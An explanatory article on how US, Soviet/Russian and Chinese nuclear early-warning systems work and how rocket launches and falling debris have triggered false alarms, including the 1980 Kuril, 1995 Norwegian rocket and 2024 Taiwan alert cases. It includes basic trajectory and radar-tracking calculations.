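# How nuclear early-warning systems can mistake space debris and routine rocket launches for attacks

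## How does a nuclear early-warning system decide that an attack has begun?

A nuclear early-warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects a missile attack and reports it to a country's leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War, and the United States, Russia and China run them today. They watch mainly for two types of missile. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and reaches another continent in about half an hour. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can be launched much closer to its target and arrive sooner. Both burn their engines only for the first few minutes of flight, called the boost phase. Their warheads then coast through space before falling back into the atmosphere.

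Many harmless objects resemble a missile during part of its flight. Satellite launchers, research rockets and training missiles climb on similar plumes of hot gas, and old rocket bodies fall out of orbit at similar speeds. In October 1979 a US radar picked up a rocket body close to re-entry and generated a false report of a missile launch, according to the Senate inquiry by Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket apparently set off an alarm in the Russian system, a case that Podvig (2025) reconstructs in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. How close such a false alarm can come to causing a launch order depends on the steps between a sensor reading and a leader's decision, which differ a good deal between the United States and Russia.

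### What satellites and radars measure

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch. The system then compares the plume's signature with those of earlier missile launches, as Hart and Goldwater described for the US satellites of 1980. This works only while the engine burns. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, puts this boost phase at four to seven minutes for a Russian missile, while Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, give about three minutes for current missiles. The satellite data show where a rocket started, how it climbed and roughly what kind of booster it was, but not what it carries.

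*Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) notes that the heat sensors of the Defense Support Program, the satellite series on which the United States relied from 1970, registered forest fires and volcanic eruptions as well as missiles. Hart and Goldwater called setting the sensitivity a continuing problem, because the detectors must catch every missile launch without overwhelming operators with irrelevant signals. The US system leaned towards sensitivity, so its operators had to examine many detections that turned out to be harmless.

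A radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes from a solid object, which gives the object's position and, over successive echoes, its speed and direction. Because a warhead coasts after the boost phase, a computer can predict from its track where it will come down. A short track gives only a general area, called the threat fan, which narrows as more echoes come in. Radar detection is delayed because a ground radar cannot detect an object below its horizon. Wright and Fetter put the detection range for a long-range missile on a typical path at around 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres. Several of the US radars also track satellites, so objects in orbit pass through their beams all the time.

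The United States requires two independent kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, to confirm an attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. The two kinds seldom fail together. A forest fire gives off heat but returns no radar echo from space, while a dead rocket body returns an echo but has no burning engine. The rule helps less with a harmless rocket, which has a hot plume and a solid body just as a missile does. Operators then have to rely on where the rocket started, what type it is and where it is heading.

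Dual phenomenology matters most for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on sensor data alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded. According to Wright and Fetter, the United States keeps the option of launching its silo-based ICBMs on warning, but current doctrine allows it only if satellites and radars have both detected the attack. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account by an Air Force officer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a looser rule, under which commanders wait for a second source before any significant action "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence". Wright and Fetter mention no such exception in current doctrine.

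Waiting for radar confirmation takes time, and an attacker could lengthen the delay. Wright and Fetter calculate that a ground radar would not detect a warhead flying at an altitude of only 120 kilometres until it was perhaps 1,000 kilometres away. Confirmation would come about five minutes later than for an ordinary ICBM, which would also delay the earliest possible US launch on warning.

### The US sequence, minute by minute

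Two commands handle most of the US warning process. NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, is a joint US and Canadian headquarters that assesses threats to the continent. STRATCOM, the US Strategic Command, controls the nuclear forces. The table follows the ICBM column in Wright and Fetter, who took it largely from Blair. The steps between minutes 17 and 27 come only from Blair. Neither timeline separates what machines do from what people do, so the right-hand column draws on Blair's descriptions of each step and on Hart and Goldwater's.

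| Minutes after launch | Event | Machine or person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plume and send the data to warning teams at several headquarters | Automated |
| 1 to 4 | Analysis of launch site, booster type and ascent profile | Software and analysts together |
| 4 | NORAD and STRATCOM teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America | Human judgement |
| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and connect advisers | Human judgement |
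| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one | Human judgement |
| About 10 | Radars detect the warheads, computers update the predicted targets, teams confirm the attack | Automated detection, human confirmation |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates | Human judgement |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives an order, the Pentagon transmits it, launch crews authenticate it | People, using codes |
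| 22 to 27 | US ICBMs leave their silos | Automated once crews have sent the launch signals |
| About 30 | Enemy warheads explode | |

The confidence level reported at minute 4 determines whether the sequence continues. A report of "no confidence" stops it before the president hears anything, and a report of "medium" is enough to continue it. The teams have about three minutes to assign a level, using only satellite data because the radars have nothing to detect yet. They judge a result that software has already processed and that suggests a booster type and launch site.

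On this timeline, STRATCOM's commander presents the options for a nuclear response, with a recommendation, at minutes 9 to 10, about when the first radar evidence arrives. Blair allows for even later confirmation, between minutes 10 and 15. In the slowest case, the president would have two minutes left to deliberate after the second sensor confirmed or contradicted the first. Dual phenomenology is therefore a safeguard on the launch order, while the president's notification and much of the first briefing can be based on data from a single kind of sensor.

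The president can be alerted in more than one way. According to Blair, officers in the Pentagon's command centre may first ask the secretary of defense for approval to notify the president, and go straight to the White House if the secretary cannot be reached. STRATCOM may also start the call itself, even by ringing the president's mobile phone directly. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior advisers join if they can get on the line in time, but they have sometimes failed to do so in exercises and real events. They listen unless the president asks for their views.

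*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Pentagon, lists three checks on a false warning: analysts who weigh the data against the international situation, dual phenomenology, and a conference that brings independent sources together. In this account, leaders move back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses rather than proceeding automatically towards a launch, which is possible but not the default. Blair (2007) saw the same process as largely "quasi-automatic", a matter of "going to war by checklist". No machine in the US sequence can order a launch, and Blair does not claim otherwise, but he worries that people with a few minutes and a prepared script will tend to follow the script. Chambers and colleagues partly share this concern. They accept that short deadlines raise the risk of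 miscalculation, though they think a mistaken launch on a false warning is unlikely.

A submarine attack would leave even less time for this sequence. Hart and Goldwater explained that the satellites and the coastal radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to four command posts at once, so nobody had to wait for NORAD's analysis. Missiles fired from nearby waters could destroy many of the radars and command posts before the ICBMs arrived, so planners had to assume that the whole system would be available only briefly.

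### The three conferences

US officers sort detections in conference calls, so most never reach the president. The three-level procedure that Hart and Goldwater recorded in 1980 linked NORAD with the Strategic Air Command (which then ran the bombers and ICBMs), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its backup in Maryland.

A missile display conference connects the duty officers at the four posts, who compare what their screens show. It is routine, and was held more than 1,600 times in 1979. NORAD's commander ends it by judging whether the data indicate a threat to North America. Holding a conference does not put forces on the move, although a command could take its own precautions. During a false alarm on 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines before the Pentagon had opened a conference.

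If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference follows. It brings in senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts protective steps so that forces and command posts would survive a strike. These steps can continue even after the threat has been ruled out. In the June 1980 alarm, the Pentagon's duty officer called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The call still led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming. An adversary who saw the take-off could not have known that it resulted from a call meant to end the alarm.

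A missile attack conference brings together all the senior leaders, including the president, to decide whether to retaliate. Nobody had convened one by October 1980. Blair's 2019 timeline does not use the names of the three conference levels, but in it an emergency conference with the president begins between minutes 4 and 9, so a serious warning would have to pass through all three levels in a few minutes.

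### The Soviet and Russian procedure

The Soviet Union faced the same half-hour limit but planned differently. Podvig reconstructs its decisions from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, since documents are scarce. In his account, a high-level commission studied the matter in the late 1960s and recommended riding out an attack and retaliating afterwards. Planners considered launch on warning but rejected it, partly because US missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. The other reason was the location of the radars. The United States had radars in Greenland and Britain, far forward of its own territory, whereas Soviet radars stood on Soviet soil and would detect incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision.

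In peacetime the Soviet launch system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. When the early-warning system raised an alarm, it classified it, for example as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Command centres of the warning forces evaluated the alarm and passed it to the General Staff, though Podvig thinks some alarms went up automatically and people evaluated them afterwards. After validating the alarm, the General Staff's duty officer opened a conference call over the secure Kavkaz network. The call probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command from their Cheget portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases".

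The preliminary command switches on the channels through which a launch order could later pass, but does not itself launch any missiles. Podvig points out that the threshold for sending it therefore need not be very high. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could also decline, for example if a single missile looked like an accident.

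Waiting is dangerous because the first explosions might kill the people who have to give the order. The Soviet Union prepared for this with reserve command posts and with Perimeter, a system of command rockets that could transmit launch orders directly to the silos. The preliminary command gave at least one reserve post the authority to issue an order if it had detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central post. Soviet officials discussed a version that would fire without any human decision, known in popular accounts as the "Dead Hand". Podvig finds that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated in that mode.

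In the early 1980s the Soviet military moved towards launching while an attack was still under way, and hardened its silos and communications to make this possible. It would still have launched only after the first nuclear detonations. If Podvig is right, a false alarm in the Soviet system could have led at most to a preliminary command, because debris and research rockets do not produce nuclear explosions. Waiting for detonations is a stronger safeguard than adding a second sensor, but it depends on leaders being willing to let the first warheads hit before they respond.

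Russian doctrine has since allowed for a faster response. The 2020 version lists, among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, the "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment added reliable data on the "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which is broad enough to include aircraft as well as missiles. Podvig reads both as a clear statement that Russia could launch on warning data alone. He doubts that this is the preferred option, because Soviet planners' reasons for waiting still hold, and he suggests that the wording may serve to keep an attacker uncertain.

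### Who keeps the option to launch on warning

Launch on warning grew out of war planning that emphasised speed. US planners classed Soviet and later Chinese nuclear installations as "time urgent" targets, to be destroyed quickly (National Security Archive, 2019). The same reasoning made US silos and command centres targets. Launching missiles on warning keeps them from being destroyed in their silos, but it requires a decision before anyone knows for certain that a warhead is on its way.

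The United States openly keeps the option of firing before enemy missiles arrive, and Russia's doctrine reserves the same option. Blair wrote in 2007 that both countries' command and warning systems were set up to work this way in practice. Podvig disputes this for the Soviet period and doubts it for Russia today. His account is more detailed, and it explains why there is a preliminary command, which would be odd in a system meant to fire at the first warning. But he acknowledges that today's procedure may differ in some respects, and Russia's doctrine now includes an option that Soviet planners had rejected.

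China is moving towards launch on warning. The Pentagon's newest annual report on the Chinese military, released on 23 December 2025, describes an "early warning counterstrike" capability and compares it to launch on warning (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). The Pentagon also judges that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel ICBMs. These missiles are very likely meant for this posture, according to the Heritage Foundation's summary of the report. Korda's team had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to corroborate the number. The Pentagon expects China to keep refining the capability and training for it through the rest of the decade (The Washington Times 2025).

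### The sensors in service in 2026

The United States has just retired its oldest warning satellites. The last two Defense Support Program spacecraft took part in a military exercise in early September 2026, and the Space Force then moved them to a graveyard orbit, Albon reports. The programme had grown to 23 satellites, the last launched in 2007. Its successor, the Space Based Infrared System, now does the infrared monitoring while the Space Force prepares a newer network. Chambers and colleagues also list long-range ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom. A large south-facing radar in Florida, built in 1969 to detect Soviet weapons that could approach from that direction, is still operating, according to Wright and Fetter. Machine-learning tools are beginning to help process data from such sensors.

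China's warning satellites, called Tongxun Jishu Shiyan or Huoyan-1, are in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation. China probably added two in 2024 and early 2025, according to the Pentagon assessment that the Heritage Foundation summarises. The satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, which is close to the US pace. The Pentagon thinks China's large ground radars can probably corroborate those alerts. Korda concludes that, if the description is accurate, China is developing a system much like the American and Russian ones, in which two kinds of sensor support each warning.

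That description applies to Russia only while its satellites work. Russia began launching its current series of infrared warning satellites, called EKS, in 2015, and it does not publish how many are working. Gaps in their coverage would leave radars to give the warning alone. Working satellites could independently confirm or contradict a radar alarm, but according to Podvig's analysis of the Soviet system, they would give leaders little extra time to decide.

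## Why can a routine rocket launch be taken for an attack?

For the first few minutes after lift-off, a rocket carrying a satellite produces much the same data on warning sensors as a missile carrying a warhead, because the two burn similar fuels and pass through the same range of speeds. Space launches are also common. According to Wright and Fetter, the United States launched 193 space rockets in 2025, China 93 and Russia 17, more than double their combined number in 2020. The 2025 total averages one launch every 29 hours.

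US analysts classify these launches quickly because they have evidence besides the rocket's plume. Wright and Fetter write that analysts check whether the rocket left from a known space centre, whether it is a known type of space launcher, and whether it climbs as satellite launchers normally do. Analysts can also look for a notice to airmen (NOTAM), a public warning to air traffic that launch operators publish two or more days ahead. They can't identify the payload from this circumstantial evidence, and an attacker who disguised a weapon as a satellite launch would try to imitate all of it. A harmless launch becomes hard to recognise when some of this evidence is missing or never reaches the people watching the screens.

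### What the plume reveals

The main combustion products of all US missiles are water and carbon dioxide. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that these hot gases radiate strongly at infrared wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. They believe that the Soviet Union fitted its warning satellites with filters for one of these narrow bands. Water vapour and carbon dioxide in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight at the same wavelengths, so the Earth looks fairly dark and a plume stands out. The filter helps to distinguish a burning rocket from a sunlit cloud, but many space launchers burn kerosene or solid fuels that produce the same two gases, so it does little to distinguish them from missiles.

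The atmosphere also hides the start of the flight. The Soviet satellites viewed the US missile fields at a low angle, across the edge of the Earth, so a plume became visible only at a height of 10 to 15 kilometres in the shorter band, or 30 to 40 kilometres in the longer one. Forden and colleagues write that the designers gave up seeing about the first minute of flight to reduce false alarms.

The strength of the plume, the length of the burn and the timing of the stage changes all help to identify the booster. Identification reveals less about a launch's purpose when the booster has both civilian and military uses. The Soyuz rockets that carry Russian crews into orbit descend from the R-7, the first Soviet ICBM. China's Long March 2 satellite launcher belongs to the Chinese military's main family of ballistic-missile rockets, as the US broadcaster WPR has reported. A missile can also reach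 orbit if it carries less. Wright and Fetter calculate that a missile like the Minuteman III, the US land-based ICBM, could deliver 900 kilograms to a target 10,000 kilometres away or put about 510 kilograms into a low orbit, so identifying the booster would not tell an analyst which it was about to do.

### Calculating where a rocket will land

A rocket's speed and direction are more informative than its plume. *Free flight trajectory of a ballistic missile* (2016) explains that once the engine stops, a rocket follows part of an ellipse that meets the ground. A computer can therefore work out, at any moment of the boost phase, where the rocket would land if its engine stopped then.

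The calculation needs the speed at burnout (the moment the engine stops), v, and the distance from the Earth's centre, r. It compares v² with GM/r, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the Earth's mass:

Q = v² / (GM/r)

When Q equals 1, the rocket has the speed of a circular orbit, about 7.9 km/s at the Earth's surface. Below that speed, the farthest point it can reach is given by

sin(φ/2) = Q / (2 − Q)

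where φ is the range expressed as an angle at the Earth's centre.

The formula follows from the geometry of the ellipse. The speed determines the length of the ellipse's long axis, which is 2r/(2 − Q). The distances from any point on the ellipse to its two foci add up to this length, and one focus is the Earth's centre. The burnout point is a distance r from the Earth's centre, so it is rQ/(2 − Q) from the second focus. The impact point is also rQ/(2 − Q) from the second focus if it is r from the Earth's centre. The two points are farthest apart when the second focus lies on the straight line between them, which is then 2rQ/(2 − Q) long. That line is also a chord of a circle of radius r, so its length is 2r sin(φ/2). Setting the two lengths equal gives the formula.

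At the Earth's surface, GM/r is about 62.6 km²/s². A burnout speed of 6.3 km/s gives a v² of 39.7 km²/s². Dividing v² by GM/r gives Q = 0.634, so Q/(2 − Q) is 0.465. Half the range angle is the arcsine of 0.465, or 27.7 degrees. The full angle is therefore about 55 degrees, which corresponds to 6,200 kilometres along the ground.

| Burnout speed (km/s) | Q | Range angle φ | Maximum range (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
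| 3.0 | 0.144 | 9° | 1,000 |
| 4.9 | 0.384 | 27° | 3,100 |
| 6.3 | 0.634 | 55° | 6,200 |
| 7.0 | 0.783 | 80° | 8,900 |
| 7.5 | 0.899 | 110° | 12,200 |
| 7.8 | 0.972 | 142° | 15,800 |
| 7.91 | 1.000 | 180° | 20,000 |

These figures ignore the height at burnout, air resistance and the Earth's rotation. Wright and Fetter modelled whole trajectories and found ranges of 7,500 kilometres for a burnout speed of 6.3 km/s and 10,000 kilometres for 6.9 km/s. The simple formula gives 6,200 and 8,400 kilometres, about a sixth less. Most of the difference is probably because a real missile is already well above the ground and has covered some distance by burnout.

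For a few minutes, the predicted impact point of a rocket bound for orbit sweeps across whatever countries lie along its track. The closer the rocket gets to orbital speed, the more range it gains from each increase in speed. Another 0.1 km/s adds about 300 kilometres at 6.3 km/s and about 950 at 7.5 km/s. A rocket accelerating at one g gains 0.1 km/s in ten seconds. According to Forden and colleagues, the US Defense Support Program satellites also took ten seconds to scan the Earth once, so the predicted impact point could jump by hundreds of kilometres between scans. As the rocket goes from 7.0 to 7.5 km/s, which takes less than a minute at that acceleration, its maximum range grows by 3,300 kilometres. At about 7.9 km/s the impact point reaches the far side of the world and then vanishes, because the rocket's path no longer meets the ground.

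A real launcher levels off as it gains speed instead of flying for maximum range, so its impact point at a given speed is closer than the table shows. At 7.5 km/s and climbing at only 5 degrees, it would come down about 8,000 kilometres away instead of 12,200 if its engines stopped then. The impact point covers the remaining distance in the last part of the burn.

A satellite launcher also resembles a missile when it levels off. Wright and Fetter calculate that a missile could hit a target 7,500 kilometres away in about 30 minutes by burning out at 6.3 km/s and flying a high arc, or in about 21 minutes by burning out at 7.2 km/s and flying a low path. A satellite launcher passing 7.2 km/s on a shallow climb looks more like the faster missile, which would leave leaders less time to decide.

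A satellite launcher eventually reaches a higher speed than a missile. An ICBM with a range of 10,000 kilometres stops burning at about 6.9 km/s, while a launcher must reach about 7.8 km/s to stay in a low orbit. But large launchers usually take eight minutes or more to reach that speed, and US warning teams have to report how confident they are of a threat four minutes after launch. They therefore have to judge most launches before the clearest physical difference appears, which is why the launch site and advance notice matter so much. If a launcher's upper stage fails at 7 km/s, that difference never appears, and the rocket falls back to Earth along a path like a missile's.

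### The Kuril Islands launches of March 1980

Soviet missile training led to a bad prediction of this kind on the evening of 14 March 1980, when US sensors detected launches from the Kuril Islands, which run from Japan to the Kamchatka peninsula. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, wrote in a memo the next day that launches from that site were not unusual, but that the threat fan (the predicted impact area) of one missile took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (*Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, 1980). NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre opened a threat assessment conference at 21:32 and ended it five minutes later, after determining that the missiles' impact was in Kamchatka.

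The range formula gives a burnout speed of about 3 km/s for a missile travelling the roughly 1,000 kilometres from the Kurils to Kamchatka, and just over 6 km/s for the roughly 6,000 kilometres to Oregon. The fan therefore allowed for about twice the speed that the missiles needed to reach their real target area. Direction did little to help rule out an attack, because Kamchatka and Alaska both lie north-east of the islands.

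Odom mentioned "anomalies" in the computer displays without explaining them, and Hart and Goldwater recorded only that one launch "generated an unusual threat fan". The fan could have come from a short or noisy track, or from a calculation that had no data on when the engine would stop and so had to include all the speed the missile might still gain. The short flight helped the officers, because a missile that travels only 1,000 kilometres comes down in less than ten minutes and its track soon shows how short its range is. Ruling out a missile on a longer path would have taken them longer.

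The Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 21:30, two minutes before the conference opened. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which the president could direct a war, began rolling at 21:32. Odom, who joined the call within a minute, thought the procedures had worked well. He conceded that the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but what he heard on the line persuaded him that calling it had been prudent.

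The two documents differ on the number of missiles. Odom described two tracks and the impact of "both missiles". Seven months later, Hart and Goldwater reported that four SS-N-6 missiles, a type of SLBM, had been fired "as part of Soviet troop training". Both accounts could be right if the sensors had produced tracks for only two of the four missiles when the conference began, but this explanation appears in neither document. The senators also dated the event to 15 March, perhaps because they used Greenwich time.

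Such escalations were rare. The Senate inquiry counted 147 missile display conferences on possibly threatening detections between January 1979 and June 1980, but only four threat assessment conferences. Only one of the four, prompted by the Kuril launches, involved real missiles in flight. Computer faults and mistakes caused two of the others, and an old rocket body caused the third.

### The Norwegian research rocket of January 1995

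The most famous misread launch was that of a scientific rocket. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American researchers fired a Black Brant XII from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was a sounding rocket, which carries instruments into space and falls back without entering orbit. The rocket had four stages, was 21 metres long and weighed about six tons, according to Higgins's *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, published in The Independent the following week. It took off at 06:24 GMT, climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and came down in the sea off Spitsbergen about 23 minutes later. It flew towards the North Pole and away from Russia, but it passed through the field of view of the Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula.

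Andøya had launched more than 600 research rockets by then without causing an alarm, but this one was much larger and more powerful. To reach an altitude of 1,500 kilometres, a rocket has to leave the atmosphere at about 4.9 km/s. At that speed it could fly about 3,100 kilometres if aimed for maximum range, far enough to reach Moscow, which is less than 2,000 kilometres from Andøya. Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the Russian warning forces, made the same argument but put the range at 3,500 kilometres. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) also quotes him as saying that, early in the flight, civilian and nuclear missiles "look practically the same".

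#### Why the radar data resembled a Trident

Forden and colleagues compared the Black Brant rocket's path with that of a Trident, the US submarine-launched missile, to work out what the radar would have detected. The rocket's first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third also burned out below the radar's horizon, but its momentum carried it into view, where it trailed the rest of the rocket at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage then rose into view at a speed and height that matched a Trident flying on its second stage. Finally, the Black Brant shed its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident would.

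The radar's resolution was too low to distinguish the research rocket from a Trident by shape. It received echoes in the same order that a Trident would have produced, and Forden and colleagues think it almost certain that the radar's computers were programmed to raise an alarm at such a series. They inferred this from the trajectories, because Russia has never released official details. If they are right, the software worked as intended, but the pattern it was programmed to detect also matched a research rocket.

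Forden and colleagues attribute the alarm over the Black Brant, a single rocket flying away from Russia, to its route. It crossed the path that ICBMs from the main US Minuteman fields would take to Moscow. A Trident missile on that course could have set off nuclear explosions at high altitude to blind the Russian radars, so that they could not measure the attack coming behind it. A Trident attack from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected it. A warning officer considering this scenario could not dismiss the rocket just because it was heading north.

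#### The notice

Norway had announced the launch. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry sent a note to the embassies in Oslo and asked them to pass it on to their governments. The note covered three rockets, which could go up on any morning from 15 January to 10 February. It named the Black Brant XII, mentioned its four stages and listed the areas of sea where they would fall, but it did not give the rocket's size or the height it would reach. Higgins found that Norway had also published a NOTAM (a notice to pilots), and that on the day of the launch it broadcast the time and place on shipping frequencies and told regional air traffic control.

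Podvig thinks the alarm most likely happened because the notice never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not the warning command centre either. He adds that the rocket's unusual size may have contributed. If the notice was lost in Moscow, better delivery would have prevented the alarm. But a crew that did receive it might still have been unprepared for a rocket that flew like a Trident, because the more than 600 rockets launched earlier from Andøya were small. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

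#### Did Yeltsin open the nuclear suitcase?

Podvig accepts that the radar detected the rocket, that the warning system by all indications raised an alarm, and that the information apparently reached a command centre in Moscow. The rest is disputed, partly because the first public report was wrong. That afternoon the Russian news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot down a rocket, but Russia had no missile defences in the region that could have done so. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

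The next day President Boris Yeltsin told Interfax that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time. He said he had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals, and that they had "tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end". *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*, the Moscow Times article that carried his remarks, said it was unclear whether he meant the Cheget, the nuclear command terminal.

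Later popular accounts took him to mean that. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*, submarine commanders were ordered to prepare for a nuclear response, and Yeltsin was given the Cheget and consulted his advisers before deciding that the rocket was harmless. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* went further and described Russia as briefly ready to launch an all-out nuclear strike on the United States.

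People doubted Yeltsin's story from the start. Russia's new ambassador to Oslo had called the affair "nothing but a misunderstanding", and Yeltsin gave no sign that Moscow would protest officially. Diplomats told The Moscow Times that he might be exaggerating for domestic reasons. His army was fighting badly in Chechnya, and he used the incident to praise its vigilance. Higgins reported that some Western military observers in Moscow thought he might have made up the suitcase episode entirely. The rocket was one of the largest ever launched from Andøya and was full of transmitters, but Yeltsin said that it was small and that Norway had not expected Russia to notice it.

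Podvig's later research supports the doubters. Drawing on an oral-history workshop on the incident that the scholar Benoît Pelopidas wrote up in 2015, he found that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter had confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day. A 2014 letter from Blair to Podvig also provides some evidence that someone demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after the launch, which could explain how Yeltsin came to talk about it. However, Podvig had earlier described Yeltsin as "directly involved" in assessing the alarm and deciding against retaliation, in the 2000 article with Forden and Postol.

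Neither version rests on released documents. Podvig's relies on the lack of confirmation and on second-hand testimony, which is not proof. But the claim that Yeltsin opened the terminal depends heavily on his own word, and he had a reason to dramatise. The former CIA director James Woolsey gave Congress a milder description in 1996, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History: "not a full strategic alert", but "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". Podvig argues that even if Yeltsin did use the terminal, the most he and his commanders could have done under the standard procedure was to send the preliminary command, which does not launch anything. There is no account of them sending it. The evidence for a serious radar misreading is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Russia nearly fired.

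#### What the satellites could rule out

Russia had an independent but incomplete check on the radar that morning. Forden and colleagues found that its warning satellites were then monitoring the US missile fields around the clock and would have detected any ICBM launch within minutes. An attack meant to blind the radars would make little sense unless missiles followed. The absence of such launches probably helped Russian leaders conclude that they were not under attack, although they reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert.

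Russia's satellites could not identify the rocket. They watched the missile fields in the continental United States, and the reassurance came from seeing no missile plumes there. Russia had no reliable way to detect submarine-launched Trident missiles coming from the Atlantic or the Pacific.

Even that check had weakened by 2000, because most of the satellites had failed or reached the end of their lives. Forden and colleagues reported a US Congressional Budget Office estimate that the remaining ones could watch the US missile fields for no more than 17 hours a day. If a similar rocket had flown during the other seven hours, Russian commanders would have had a radar track that looked like a Trident and no current view of those fields.

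### Taiwan's missile alert of January 2024

In 2024 Taiwan warned its public about a missile even though its military knew that the object was a satellite launcher. At 15:03 on 9 January, China launched a Long March 2C rocket from the Xichang space centre with an astronomy satellite called Einstein Probe. Howarth reports in *Taiwan braces for Chinese 'missile' strike following Defense Ministry comms blunder* that phones across Taiwan received an air raid alert at 15:17. According to the Chinese text, China had launched a satellite that had already crossed the island's southern airspace, but the English text read "Missile flyover Taiwan airspace".

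The Associated Press' *Taiwan's Defense Ministry mistranslates an alert, erroneously saying China launched a missile* (2024) and other news reports described this as a translation error. The ministry gave a slightly different explanation in a statement quoted in TWZ's *Chinese Rocket Launch Rattles Taiwan*, saying that "the default English message was not revised". In other words, the alert template called any such object a missile unless somebody changed the wording. The military had classified the launch correctly within minutes, but the English half of the alert still called it a missile.

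The ministry said that it had sent the alert because the rocket had unexpectedly flown over southern Taiwan, where it was already above the atmosphere. TWZ described the launch as unannounced. These reasons do not fully explain the alert, and the decision to warn people evidently did not depend on how dangerous the object was. Overt Defense's *Taiwan’s Military Apologizes for Alert Mistaking Space Launch for Missile Flyover* (2024) pointed out that Chinese space launches on 9 November, 10 December and 30 December 2023 had also passed through Taiwan's airspace or its air defence identification zone, the wider area in which it monitors approaching aircraft, without leading to an alert. The Taipei Times (2024) added that Taiwan had sent no such message in 2022, when China fired missiles over the island after a visit by the speaker of the US House of Representatives.

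The timing made the mistake worse, because Taiwan was to elect a president four days later. WPR reported that each of the two main parties accused the other of exploiting the launch. The foreign minister, Joseph Wu, was giving a press conference to foreign journalists when the alert sounded on phones. He told them that it was a satellite and carried on, though he also counted the launch as part of a pattern of Chinese harassment. The ministry apologised the same day. Public alerts of this kind are not connected to nuclear forces, so the case is weak evidence of how close a warning system might come to a launch order. But it shows that errors can be introduced after analysts have correctly identified a launch.

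Taiwan's defence ministry has since described such flights more plainly. On 24 July 2026 it reported that a carrier rocket had left Xichang the previous evening and crossed the identification zone on its way to the western Pacific, according to the Central News Agency's *國防部：中共23日發射運載火箭 經過台灣防空識別區* (2026). Four days later the ministry gave the public two days' notice that another carrier rocket would launch that Thursday and probably cross the zone, according to Focus Taiwan's *Chinese rocket launch expected to pass through Taiwan ADIZ* (2026).

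## Why can falling debris or a damaged satellite be taken for an attack?

An old rocket stage falling out of orbit has no exhaust plume for satellites to detect, so the error usually begins with a radar. The radar detects a real object, but the computer may calculate the wrong path for it.

### Fitting a path to a few echoes

To predict an object's path, a radar's computer needs six numbers: three for its position and three for its velocity. If air resistance is small, the computer can then use gravity to calculate the rest of the path, forwards to an impact point and backwards to a launch point. Every measurement is slightly off, so no path fits them all exactly. A standard method, least squares, picks the path with the smallest sum of squared differences from the measurements.

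A short track gives a good position but a poor velocity. If N echoes are spread evenly over a time T, and each has a position error of σ, the velocity error in that direction is about

σᵥ = σ√12 / (T√N)

A radar can estimate an object's velocity by fitting a line to its measured positions over time. The slope of the line is the velocity, and the usual formula gives its error as σ divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)², where σ is the error in each position, t is the time of each echo and t̄ is the average of those times. For evenly spread echoes, the sum is roughly NT²/12, where N is the number of echoes and T is the time they span. If each position has an error of 2 kilometres, ten echoes over 20 seconds give a velocity error of 0.11 km/s, while 30 echoes over a minute reduce it to 0.02 km/s.

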